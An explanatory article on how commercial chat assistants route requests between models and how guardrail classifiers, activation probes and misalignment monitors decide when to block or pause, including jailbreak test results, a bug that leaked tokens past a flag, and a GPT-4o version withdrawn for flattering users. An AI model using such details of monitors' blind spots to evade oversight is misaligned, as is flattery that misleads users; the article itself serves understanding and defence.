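# Model routing and guardrail layers in commercial chat assistants, and how to judge a product made of several models

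## What happens between a user's message and the assistant's reply?

A chat assistant is a commercial service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that answers messages written in ordinary language. A language model writes the answers. Strictly, a *model* is one trained set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a neural network turns one text into another. The *product* is everything the user gets under one name: one or several models, the software that chooses between them, the checks on requests and replies, the instructions that the company puts ahead of each conversation, and the interface.

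*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often collect evidence about assistants through the API, the interface that developers' programs use, and that the resulting scores influence purchases and policy. So when someone says "this assistant scores 90%" or "this assistant is safe", the first question is what exactly the testers tested. The possible answers depend on what lies between a user's message and the reply.

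### One message, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small online shop pastes a page of server logs into an assistant and asks whether somebody has broken in, and how. Providers do not disclose every step in handling such a request, and the order differs between products, but documents from OpenAI and Anthropic describe most of the steps.

The first influence on the reply is the user's account. The subscription plan determines which models are available, and the provider's guess about who is writing affects how freely they answer. ChatGPT estimates whether an account's owner is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, its usual hours of activity and its patterns of use, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. If the estimate is under 18, the account may move into ChatGPT for Teens even if its owner has used the adult version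 before, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The move affects the model's own behavior as well as the filters around it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to keep stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders, and to avoid romantic roleplay, when the company knows or predicts that the user is a minor, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the release. The same model refuses a broader range of help with computer security when an account looks risky, as OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). If the shop owner's account looks risky, the model may refuse to answer the question about how the intruder got in, even though it would answer another customer.

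Next, the provider, or a developer building on the model, places a set of instructions called the *system prompt* before the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and Anthropic's updates to that prompt do not apply to the API.

In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives a small demonstration of how much a system prompt can shape a reply. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 forbids drawing well-known characters and gives an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the parent's request, Claude declined to draw Sonic and produced a skateboarding axolotl. One trial without a control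 proves little in general, but the model is very unlikely to have chosen that axolotl because of its weights alone.

Anthropic also rewrites prompts without changing the model's version number. Willison's archive has prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025 and January 2026, and two updates for Claude Opus 4. The published text is only one version, which Anthropic uses in some chats with web search turned off. When Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from that text, Claude described further blocks of instructions covering web search, past chats and memory (notes the product keeps from earlier conversations). Models' descriptions of their own set-up are unreliable, but Anthropic confirms that unpublished versions exist. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. But OpenAI considers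 prompts less effective than further training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

The request then goes through automated checks. These are part of the *guardrails*, the checks and rules outside the answering model that can block, change or redirect a request or a reply. Anthropic runs safety classifiers, which label text as allowed or not, on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. The classifiers cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. So a fragment of the attacker's code in the pasted logs might trigger a check even though the question is innocent. The product can then refuse the request or use a *fallback*, which means sending it to another, usually less capable, model. Requests to Fable 5 for offensive security techniques currently go to Opus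 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

A *router* is a component that chooses which model gets the user's message. OpenAI built GPT-5 around one in August 2025, to choose between a fast model and a slower one for harder problems. In today's ChatGPT, much of the choice depends on the user's plan and settings. Free accounts get GPT-5.6 Luna. Paying users have a menu for setting the *reasoning effort*, the amount of thinking the model may do before it answers, on a scale that starts at Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Some choices are still automatic. ChatGPT Business has a setting that lets the product add thinking even when the user has selected Instant, and subscribers to the $200 Pro plan are switched to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. In OpenAI's *Model Release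 Notes*, the word "fallback" also covers this second kind of switch, which is due to usage limits and unrelated to safety.

The model now writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It may stop to use tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and whatever they return becomes part of the text it works from. For the shop owner, a search might find last week's warning about a security hole in the shop's software; without the search, the same model would have to rely on its training. Sources can also vary with how the user reaches the model. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT drew mostly on editorial and review sites in the app but shifted towards manufacturers and brands through the API. The two conditions also differed in model configuration, so search alone may not account for the shift.

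Checks continue while the reply appears on the screen. In higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activity. If they detect a pattern that suggests the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. The reply then either resumes or ends. Anthropic's classifiers can also stop a reply mid-stream, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, if a developer has set up a fallback for streamed replies, a second model continues from the first model's partial reply, so a single answer can contain sentences from two models.

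How much the user learns about this process depends on how the product labels its models. After a fallback, Claude's apps show a notice and mark the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, and the menu stays on that model for the rest of the conversation. ChatGPT's menu is less specific. Someone who picks GPT-6 at an ordinary thinking level gets a model called GPT-6 Sol, but the menu entry omits "Sol".

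Some monitoring runs during or after the exchange. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra reviews the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause a task that seems to go beyond what the user intended. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. Accounts that reach set thresholds for biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk may also get a deeper review, which can lead to a stricter configuration or loss of access. If the shop owner repeatedly asks how to exploit holes like the one in the logs, later messages may be handled under tighter rules from the start.

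In this chain, only the choice of model (including any switch at a usage limit) and a safety fallback can change which model weights produce the reply. Every other step can alter or withhold the answer without changing the model.

### Model, configuration and product

Between the bare model and the whole product, it is useful to distinguish a *configuration*, which is one model together with a particular set of safeguards and settings. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same weights, and only approved customers can use Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Commercial names do not reliably distinguish between models, configurations and products.

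In ChatGPT, the name GPT-6 covers two models. GPT-6 Sol answers at the levels from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra answers at the Pro level. If a colleague complains that "GPT-6" got a tax question wrong, either model could have given the answer.

One model can also go by two names. Astra appears in the chat menu as GPT-6 Pro and in Codex as GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan can use it in Codex but not in Chat. A model offered under a second name may also run with different settings. In the GPT-5 generation, gpt-5-thinking-pro was gpt-5-thinking with extra computation running in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations in that setting because it judged the existing results to be strong proxies. That judgement may well have been right, but the evidence came from gpt-5-thinking without the extra computation.

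Requests to the same model can also be handled differently on different *surfaces*, the places where people use a product, such as the web app, a coding tool or the API. For example, a flagged request to Fable 5 in the Claude app falls back to an Opus model by default, which answers instead. In the API, unless the developer has switched fallbacks on, a request that a classifier declines at the outset returns no text and a "refusal" code.

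Apps and APIs differ on ordinary questions too. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to the apps and APIs of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran each prompt five times, in a fresh chat, with memory and other personal features off. They also disabled tools, though with Gemini they could only ask it not to search the web. Across nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), the APIs were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the apps. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both were tested through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts or varying the API's settings did not reliably close the gap.

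Companies do not generally reveal the exact version behind each reply in the app, so the researchers had to match each app to the closest documented API model. Part of the gap between the API and app scores could therefore come from different weights, rather than from the same model doing worse inside its own product. This hardly matters to a buyer who uses the app, since the API score overstated the app's performance either way. Subtracting a few points from the API score would not be a safe correction. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, found that the largest and most consistent differences between ways of accessing the model were in readability, formatting and how the assistant engaged the user. Several differences reversed direction when the underlying GPT model changed.

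### Routing inside a single model

The routers in chat assistants sit outside the models and choose between separately served ones, each with its own price and weaknesses. They are easy to confuse with the gate inside a "mixture-of-experts" model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and the gate sends each token to a few of them. In an illustration from *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), the gate sends the token "We" to experts 1 and 3 and the token "love" to experts 2 and 4. This design is meant to give the model more capacity without a proportional rise in computation per token. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) explains that the gate is trained with the rest of the network and that applications calling the model cannot observe its choices.

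To tell a gate from a model router, it is better to check whether the parts form one trained set of weights than how often the system chooses between them. Most model routers choose once per request or conversation turn, but *TokenRouter* (2026) switches between whole language models from one token to the next, nearly as finely as a gate does. If the parts form one trained set of weights, benchmarking the model also tests its gate, and the score belongs to that one model. If a router stands in front of several models, a score for one of them doesn't show how often the router would have picked it.

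### What did the testers test?

The system card for Astra contains safety results for both a model and a configuration. OpenAI ran its main tests with difficult requests, and its tests of resistance to manipulative prompts, on the model without its production safeguards. It ran the tests for teenage users with the under-18 protections in place. A reader could easily quote both sets of results as "ChatGPT's safety scores". Neither set applies to someone on the free plan, whose messages go to GPT-5.6 Luna.

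Safety classifiers can also make capability scores hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains a testing tool called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, if a safety classifier declines a test question, the answer typically scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure at the task. If the tester turns on fallbacks, another model may supply some of the answers, and Inspect records which ones. A poor result for Fable 5 on a security benchmark might therefore reflect its own ability, the classifier's refusals or the ability of Opus 4.8 as the fallback model, depending on settings that a headline score leaves out.

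The date of the test belongs with those settings. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that many updates happen silently, so auditors can't assume that even a model identified by name stays the same. A test in March may have used a different system prompt, or different weights, from the ones that answer the shop owner in December.

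## How does a router choose between a fast model and a slower, stronger one?

The shop owner's question about the server logs could go to a fast model that answers within seconds or to a slower one that works through the logs for a minute or more. *Performance routing* means choosing between such models to improve speed, cost or quality. In a chat assistant, the slower option is usually a reasoning model, which produces a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

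### The decision rule

A router should send a request to the stronger model when the predicted gain in quality, valued in money, exceeds the extra cost and delay:

$$v\,(q_S - q_F) > (c_S - c_F) + d$$

Here $q_F$ and $q_S$ are the chances that the fast and the strong model answer well, $v$ is the value of a good answer, $c_F$ and $c_S$ are the costs of running the two models, and $d$ is the monetary equivalent of the user's extra wait. If a good answer is worth 50 cents and the strong model costs 9 cents more to run, it is worth using only if it raises the chance of a good answer by more than 18 percentage points. If the extra wait is as bad for the user as losing 6 cents, the threshold rises to 30 points.

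*R2-Router* (2026) controls the trade-off between quality and cost with a single parameter, $\lambda$. Its *oracle*, an imaginary router that always makes the best choice, picks the response with the highest value of $(1-\lambda)Q - \lambda C$, where $Q$ is quality and $C$ is cost. At $\lambda = 0$ the oracle picks the highest-quality response regardless of cost, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 it picks the cheapest. With two models, this is the rule above without the term for delay.

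A router can use the same formula to choose how long a response should be. R2-Router's dataset includes each model's quality at a range of output lengths, so its oracle can choose a model and a length together. The best quality the oracle could achieve on this dataset was 0.98, compared with 0.90 on SPROUT, an older dataset with one response per model for each question.

A router has to predict the chances in the rule from the request, before either model has answered. Whoever runs the router judges how much a good answer is worth. With a flat-rate subscription, the company pays for the computation and the customer uses the answer, so they have reason to set $v$ and $d$ differently. Much of the argument about ChatGPT's router is about this difference.

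### A worked example

In an invented set of 100 tasks, the fast model solves 70. The strong model solves the same 70 and 15 more, and neither solves the remaining 15. Each task costs 1 cent on the fast model and 10 cents on the strong one. A solved task is worth 50 cents, and users don't mind waiting.

| Policy | Tasks the strong model attempts | Tasks solved | Running cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
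| Fast model only | 0 | 70 | $1.00 | $34.00 |
| Strong model only | 100 | 85 | $10.00 | $32.50 |
| Random 20% to the strong model | 20 | 73 | $2.80 | $33.70 |
| Imperfect router | 20 | 80 | $2.80 | $37.20 |
| Perfect router | 15 | 85 | $2.35 | $40.15 |

If a router sends a random 20% of tasks to the strong model, on average only 3 of them are among the 15 where that model makes a difference. A perfect router sends exactly those 15 and matches the strong model's score for less than a quarter of the price. The imperfect router in the table sends 10 of the 15, plus 10 others where the strong model makes no difference. It costs the same as random routing and solves 7 more tasks on average.

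The two kinds of routing error have different costs. When the router leaves one of the 15 with the fast model, it saves 9 cents but loses a solution worth 50, a net loss of 41 cents. When it escalates a task that the strong model can't improve, it wastes 9 cents. The router should therefore escalate whenever the chance that the strong model will make the difference is above 18%. If a solved task were worth only 10 cents, a missed one would cost 1 cent and a needless escalation would still cost 9, so the router should escalate only when that chance is at least 90%. Including a cost for delay raises the threshold further.

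The same router can use the stronger model too rarely for a person debugging a payment system and respond too slowly to a person who wants a synonym, even when its predictions about the two models are equally accurate for both people.

In the example, the strong model also does at least as well as the fast one on every task, so routing can save money but can't raise the score above 85. If the fast model could also solve 5 of the tasks that the strong one fails, a perfect router would score 90, more than either model alone.

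### Judging the request or judging the answer

The methods described so far choose a model before any answer exists. A *cascade* instead tries a cheap model first, checks its answer, and moves to a larger model only if the answer isn't good enough. FrugalGPT, from 2023, is an early example for language models. RouteLLM, from 2024, instead trained routers to choose from the request alone, using records of which of two answers people preferred.

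*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) points out that a router can't change its first choice. A cascade can switch to a stronger model if the first answer is poor, but it always pays for the first attempt. In the invented example, a cascade with a free and flawless checker would run the fast model on all 100 tasks, find the 30 failures and send them all to the strong model, including the 15 that the strong model also fails. It would solve 85 tasks for $4.00, compared with $2.35 for the perfect router.

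That comparison makes the router look better than it should, because a perfect router has to predict how well both models will do, while a perfect checker only has to recognise a wrong answer. Recognising one can be easy when the shop owner asks for a program, because the system can run it and see whether it crashes. Advice on whether to tell customers about the break-in can't be tested this way, and the checker may be another model with its own weaknesses.

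*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates how much it helps to see answers before choosing a model. An ideal router that picked a model for each question in advance made 54% fewer errors than the best single model. With a free and perfect judge of finished answers, the reduction was 66% with one attempt and 82% with ten. No real product has such a judge, so these figures are upper limits.

The Unified Approach paper also proposes *cascade routing*, which combines the two methods. The system can pick a model as a router would, check the answer, and then stop or pick again.

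Another drawback of a cascade in a chat window is that the product must either hold back the first answer until it has been checked or replace text the user has already started reading. Users can also run a cascade themselves by judging the first reply and, if it is weak, asking a reasoning model for another. In March 2026, OpenAI simplified ChatGPT's retry menu to make this easier.

### How far real routers fall short

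*The Capability Frontier* reports that an ideal router could match the best single model's quality at 85% lower cost. It also reports a possible 54% cut in errors, because the models fail on different questions, unlike the two models in the invented example.

Actual routers capture much less. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compiled more than 400,000 instances from 21 datasets and 33 models, and compared ten representative routing methods under the same conditions. Most performed about equally well, and several recent methods, including widely deployed commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. The routers still fell far short of the oracle, mainly because they failed to find the model that could answer the question. Performance improved little with many more models in the pool or with a different embedding model, the component that turns a question into numbers a router can compare.

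Some of the gap may be impossible to close, because models' answers vary by chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, an oracle that sees one recorded answer from each and picks a correct one whenever there is one will succeed 75% of the time. No router could do better than 50%, because nothing in the question predicts which model will be right. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) examines this kind of problem, and *The Capability Frontier* uses "debiased" oracles for its estimates. Even so, a product's claim that its router picks "the best model for every question" is worth testing against a very simple rule, such as sending all mathematics and code to the slower model.

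### ChatGPT's router in 2025

OpenAI added performance routing to ChatGPT with the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Until then, subscribers had chosen from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented the replacement as "one unified system" that would apply reasoning when the answer would benefit from it. Paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking themselves.

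According to the GPT-5 system card, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit intent, such as the words "think hard about this" in a prompt. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

Each kind of evidence is limited. When a user gives up on a fast answer and switches to Thinking, the router probably chose the wrong model, but a user who waits a minute for an answer the fast model could have given may never find out. People can prefer a response because it is quick or pleasant rather than correct. Correctness can be measured only for questions with a checkable answer, which excludes much of what people ask a chat assistant.

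A second mechanism switched models based on usage rather than difficulty. Once users reached their limits, a mini version of each model took over, so the same question could go to a weaker model in the evening than in the morning. This switching continued after the GPT-5 generation. Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before their chats moved to a mini model.

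After GPT-5's launch went badly, Altman wrote on August 8 that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) carried the same explanation. It is plausible, because if the switch fails and hard questions stay with the fast model, people who expect 85 solved tasks out of 100 get 70. A server fault can also misroute requests, as happened at Anthropic the same year. But the outage can't have been the whole problem, because Altman also announced changes to the router's decision boundary, the point at which it chooses the slower model, so that users would get "the right model more often".

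OpenAI also gave users back some control over which model they used. By August 12, they could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and all paying users could select GPT-4o again, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Altman expected most people to want Auto. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* remarked that complexity "can't be eliminated, only shifted", and that users have to compensate when the router falls short.

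The router changed what people used. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to figures from Altman that Willison (2025) quoted on August 10. Willison commented that very few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o. The figures count users, including people who chose reasoning by hand, so the router may not account for the whole rise, particularly among Plus subscribers, who had a Thinking option in the menu. They also don't show whether the extra reasoning went to the questions that needed it, since a router that picked 7% of free users at random would have produced the same figure for that group.

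In November, part of the router's job moved into the models. GPT-5.1 Instant began to use "light adaptive reasoning" on tougher questions, so users who stayed with the fast model could get some extra thinking when a question was hard. GPT-5.1 Thinking adjusted its thinking time to the task. An Auto mode still chose between the two models.

On December 11, 2025, four months after launch, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, a source told the magazine WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and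 Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the feature might return once the technology improved.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treated the change as a way to save money. This is a reasonable inference, since a sevenfold rise in the share of free users on reasoning models must have been expensive. WIRED's account relies on one unnamed source. The two explanations are compatible. Under the decision rule, the delay and the cost of computation both counted against escalation, and OpenAI may have decided that the gain in quality for non-paying users didn't justify them.

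### The menu comes back

Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months, but OpenAI made it steadily less prominent. In March 2026 it introduced a menu with Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved Auto behind a "Configure" button as "Auto-switch to Thinking". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* reported that this setting was on by default. According to OpenAI, it came on automatically for people whose last chat had used Auto. In June OpenAI changed the choices to effort levels, starting with Instant, and included an option to let Instant move up to Medium when a question required it.

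On September 14, 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide, although ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons. In October, OpenAI told Plus and Pro users on its help page that Instant would not move to a higher level for complex requests, even if they asked ChatGPT to "think harder." A year earlier, typing a similar phrase had been a recommended way to get the reasoning model.

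By early December OpenAI had removed those sentences, the clearest statement of the September decision, from the page. The decision still appears to stand, because the current version says that Higher intelligence, the setting for automatic thinking, isn't available to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, and directs them to the model picker.

Companies and universities have different rules. In ChatGPT Business, Instant can still switch to thinking automatically, and this may use up the customer's reasoning allowance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. An unnecessary switch may therefore reduce a Business customer's allowance, whereas during the GPT-5.5 period automatic switching did not count towards the limits on Thinking, so OpenAI bore the cost.

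Earlier in 2026, Enterprise and Edu workspaces had an Auto option that OpenAI described as switching between Instant and Thinking. Instant no longer switches automatically to a stronger model in those workspaces unless they are configured for specialised medical routing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Older models there may still route requests for safety or for personal finance features. Two people with business accounts at different companies could therefore select Instant, paste the same spreadsheet and get different amounts of thinking.

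In August 2025, switching from the fast option to the thinking one meant switching to a different model. With GPT-6, users change models only when they switch to Pro. For free users, the Think button calls the same model that gives the ordinary replies. (OpenAI calls this model GPT-5.6 Luna on its help page but GPT-6 Luna in its October 7 release notes.) At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one. It has nearly done so for everyday chat, but users once again decide how long the model thinks.

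ChatGPT Voice still escalates automatically. Since September 2026 it has been able to pass searches and harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, using the model and effort level the user chose in advance. To reduce waiting in text chat, GPT-6 can start replying while it continues to think, then add further findings later. If that works well, it reduces the penalty for delay in the decision rule and weakens one of the reported reasons for dropping the router.

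### Why users and engineers disagreed

Engineers had good reasons to want a router. According to Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, argued that a system of several models lets a company upgrade one part at a time and gives most of the benefits of a giant model without the cost of retraining it. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, said that older models can still answer questions about facts that don't change, so routing avoids wasting the money already spent on them. Jiaxuan You also argued that single models were reaching a plateau. That claim looks weaker now, after several stronger generations from OpenAI alone, but the economic case for routing doesn't depend on it.

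The usage figures also support the engineers. If fewer than one free user in a hundred was using a reasoning model on a given day, a menu was a poor way to get difficult questions to the right model. Most people have no reason to learn which model suits a tax question, and with a decent router they don't have to.

The complaints came mostly from other users. Many had settled on a model and built their work around it, and some were attached to GPT-4o's manner. Better answers on average didn't make up for what they lost when the menu disappeared. They also suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper models. Platformer, whose author discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic, argued that users had little reason to trust a company to choose for them, because platforms will push people towards the cheapest option whenever they can. It concluded that AI companies should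 give users control and, where they can't, show which model is answering.

The suspicion was reasonable given the incentives, but it was probably wrong about what happened to free users in August 2025, because far more of them ended up using the expensive models than before. It fits December better, when OpenAI made its fastest and cheapest model the default for the same people and described this as more choice. Even in August, though, the router could easily have been a downgrade for a Plus subscriber who had always picked o3, and an average across all users would not show that loss.

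The engineers also largely agreed that routing was unreliable. "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken," said Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of the sales software company FirstQuadrant. Jiaxuan You compared building a good router to building Amazon's recommendation system, which took many specialists years. He also suspected, but could not confirm, that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, causing small contradictions. OpenAI says the router decides which model to use, and doesn't mention splitting queries.

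The better arrangement is probably an automatic default with a manual override and a label that shows which model answered. Paying ChatGPT users had roughly the first two between August 2025 and September 2026. But an override is less useful if the company can change what its settings do. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the thinking time for GPT-5.2's Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, and it mistakenly reduced Extended as well. Subscribers who had chosen longer thinking got less of it until February 4.

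## How do guardrail classifiers decide when to step in?

A safety classifier scores how likely an exchange is to be harmful, whereas a performance router estimates which model would answer a request best. The product steps in when the harm score passes a threshold. A shop owner who asks how somebody broke into a server wants much the same information as a person planning a break-in, so whoever sets the threshold is choosing how many innocent questions to interrupt in order to stop a dangerous one.

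### From written rules to a score

Anthropic's classifiers start from a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. (Anthropic uses the same word for a separate document about the values it wants Claude to have.) The example rules about chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbid acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers considered the permitted list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests. A classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to treat any mention of chemistry as dangerous.

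A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a model without the usual training to refuse to write questions across the constitution's categories, with harmful and harmless answers. They multiplied these examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They added harmless material from contractors. Finally, they fine-tuned a language model on the labelled examples, which means they continued its training on a narrower task, until it could score new text.

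For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules, then added attacks generated by automated systems that search for weaknesses, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

The trained classifier produces a score, and the developer decides which scores count as a flag. One method is to fix the false-alarm rate first. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several Anthropic classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They could then compare how many attacks each one missed. Without a common false-alarm rate, a classifier could look stronger just because it blocked more of everything.

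A product can also monitor a request without blocking it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four groups to decide whether Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block a request.

### What the classifier reads

An input check scores the request before the model starts to answer. An output check scores the reply as the model writes it, because an innocent-looking question can still lead to a harmful answer. Streaming makes this harder, since the user has already read whatever is on the screen. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output classifier to predict, from the part written so far, whether the whole reply would be harmful. In one version, the classifier produces a raw score $z_\tau$ after every token, and the score that counts after token $t$ is the highest one so far:

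$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t}\ \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts a raw score into a number between 0 and 1. The stream stops if $p_t$ exceeds the threshold. Because the score is a running maximum, harmless text later in the reply can't lower it, which suits a system that can't reverse a decision to stop. The researchers found that the running maximum improved performance.

The software around the classifier has to work too. In one of the team's tests, the classifier flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the flag, which made it seem that one participant had broken the system completely.

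Anthropic's 2025 design used separate classifiers for the request and the reply, so the output classifier evaluated the reply without the request. But a sentence such as "mix the two and heat gently" could come from a recipe or from instructions for something dangerous, depending on what the user asked. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the request and then evaluates the reply together with it.

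Someone else's text in a file or search result can also trigger a check, as with the attacker's code in the shop owner's logs. The text stays in the conversation, so if the owner returns to the original model after a fallback, the same logs may cause another fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

On long tasks, the flag may come late. Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber safeguards on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. That is very good coverage of an openly offensive task, but a model may do a good deal of work before the classifier stops it.

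### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running a second language model on every conversation takes a lot of compute. Fable 5's cyber safeguards avoid most of this by working in two stages. First, a *probe* screens all traffic. The probe is a small classifier that reads the answering model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Anything the probe flags goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

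At its simplest, a probe is a weighted sum:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The answering model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

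The researchers had to solve two problems to make such a simple probe reliable. First, a single odd word could produce a high score, so they averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Second, their labels described whole exchanges, so a harmless opening paragraph counted as harmful if the reply later turned dangerous. They therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it wasn't penalized for scoring the opening as harmless.

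The saving from two stages is easy to calculate. Let the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic be 1. If the first stage costs $c$ and passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the total is

$$c + e$$

Cunningham and colleagues first built a version with two language models. The smaller model used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The total was therefore about 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger model on all traffic, mostly from the first stage. They then replaced the smaller model with a probe that used almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduced the total to about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the earlier total, which matches the reduction they report.

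Frequent false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious because the second classifier never checks exchanges that the probe scores low. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to pass on nearly all known attacks.

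In the final system, the second stage still uses the probe's score, with a weight of 0.55, alongside the language model's score, with a weight of 0.45. The researchers found that errors made by a probe and a language-model classifier were more independent than those made by two language-model classifiers, so combining a probe with a language-model classifier caught more attacks. This doesn't mean their miss rates can simply be multiplied. The probe has to fit the model it reads, and Anthropic trained a new one when it tested similar safeguards on Opus 4.8.

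Cascades of this kind are older than chat assistants. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected the vast majority of negative examples. Anthropic trained its first stage to look for jailbreak attempts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has instead used a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about a sensitive topic, such as biology, followed by a slower one that examines whatever the first flags. A topic filter flags a student's homework as well as an attack, so it relies more heavily on the second stage.

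### How well the published systems worked

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, many of them based on the most effective attacks then known. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers on, but the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant.

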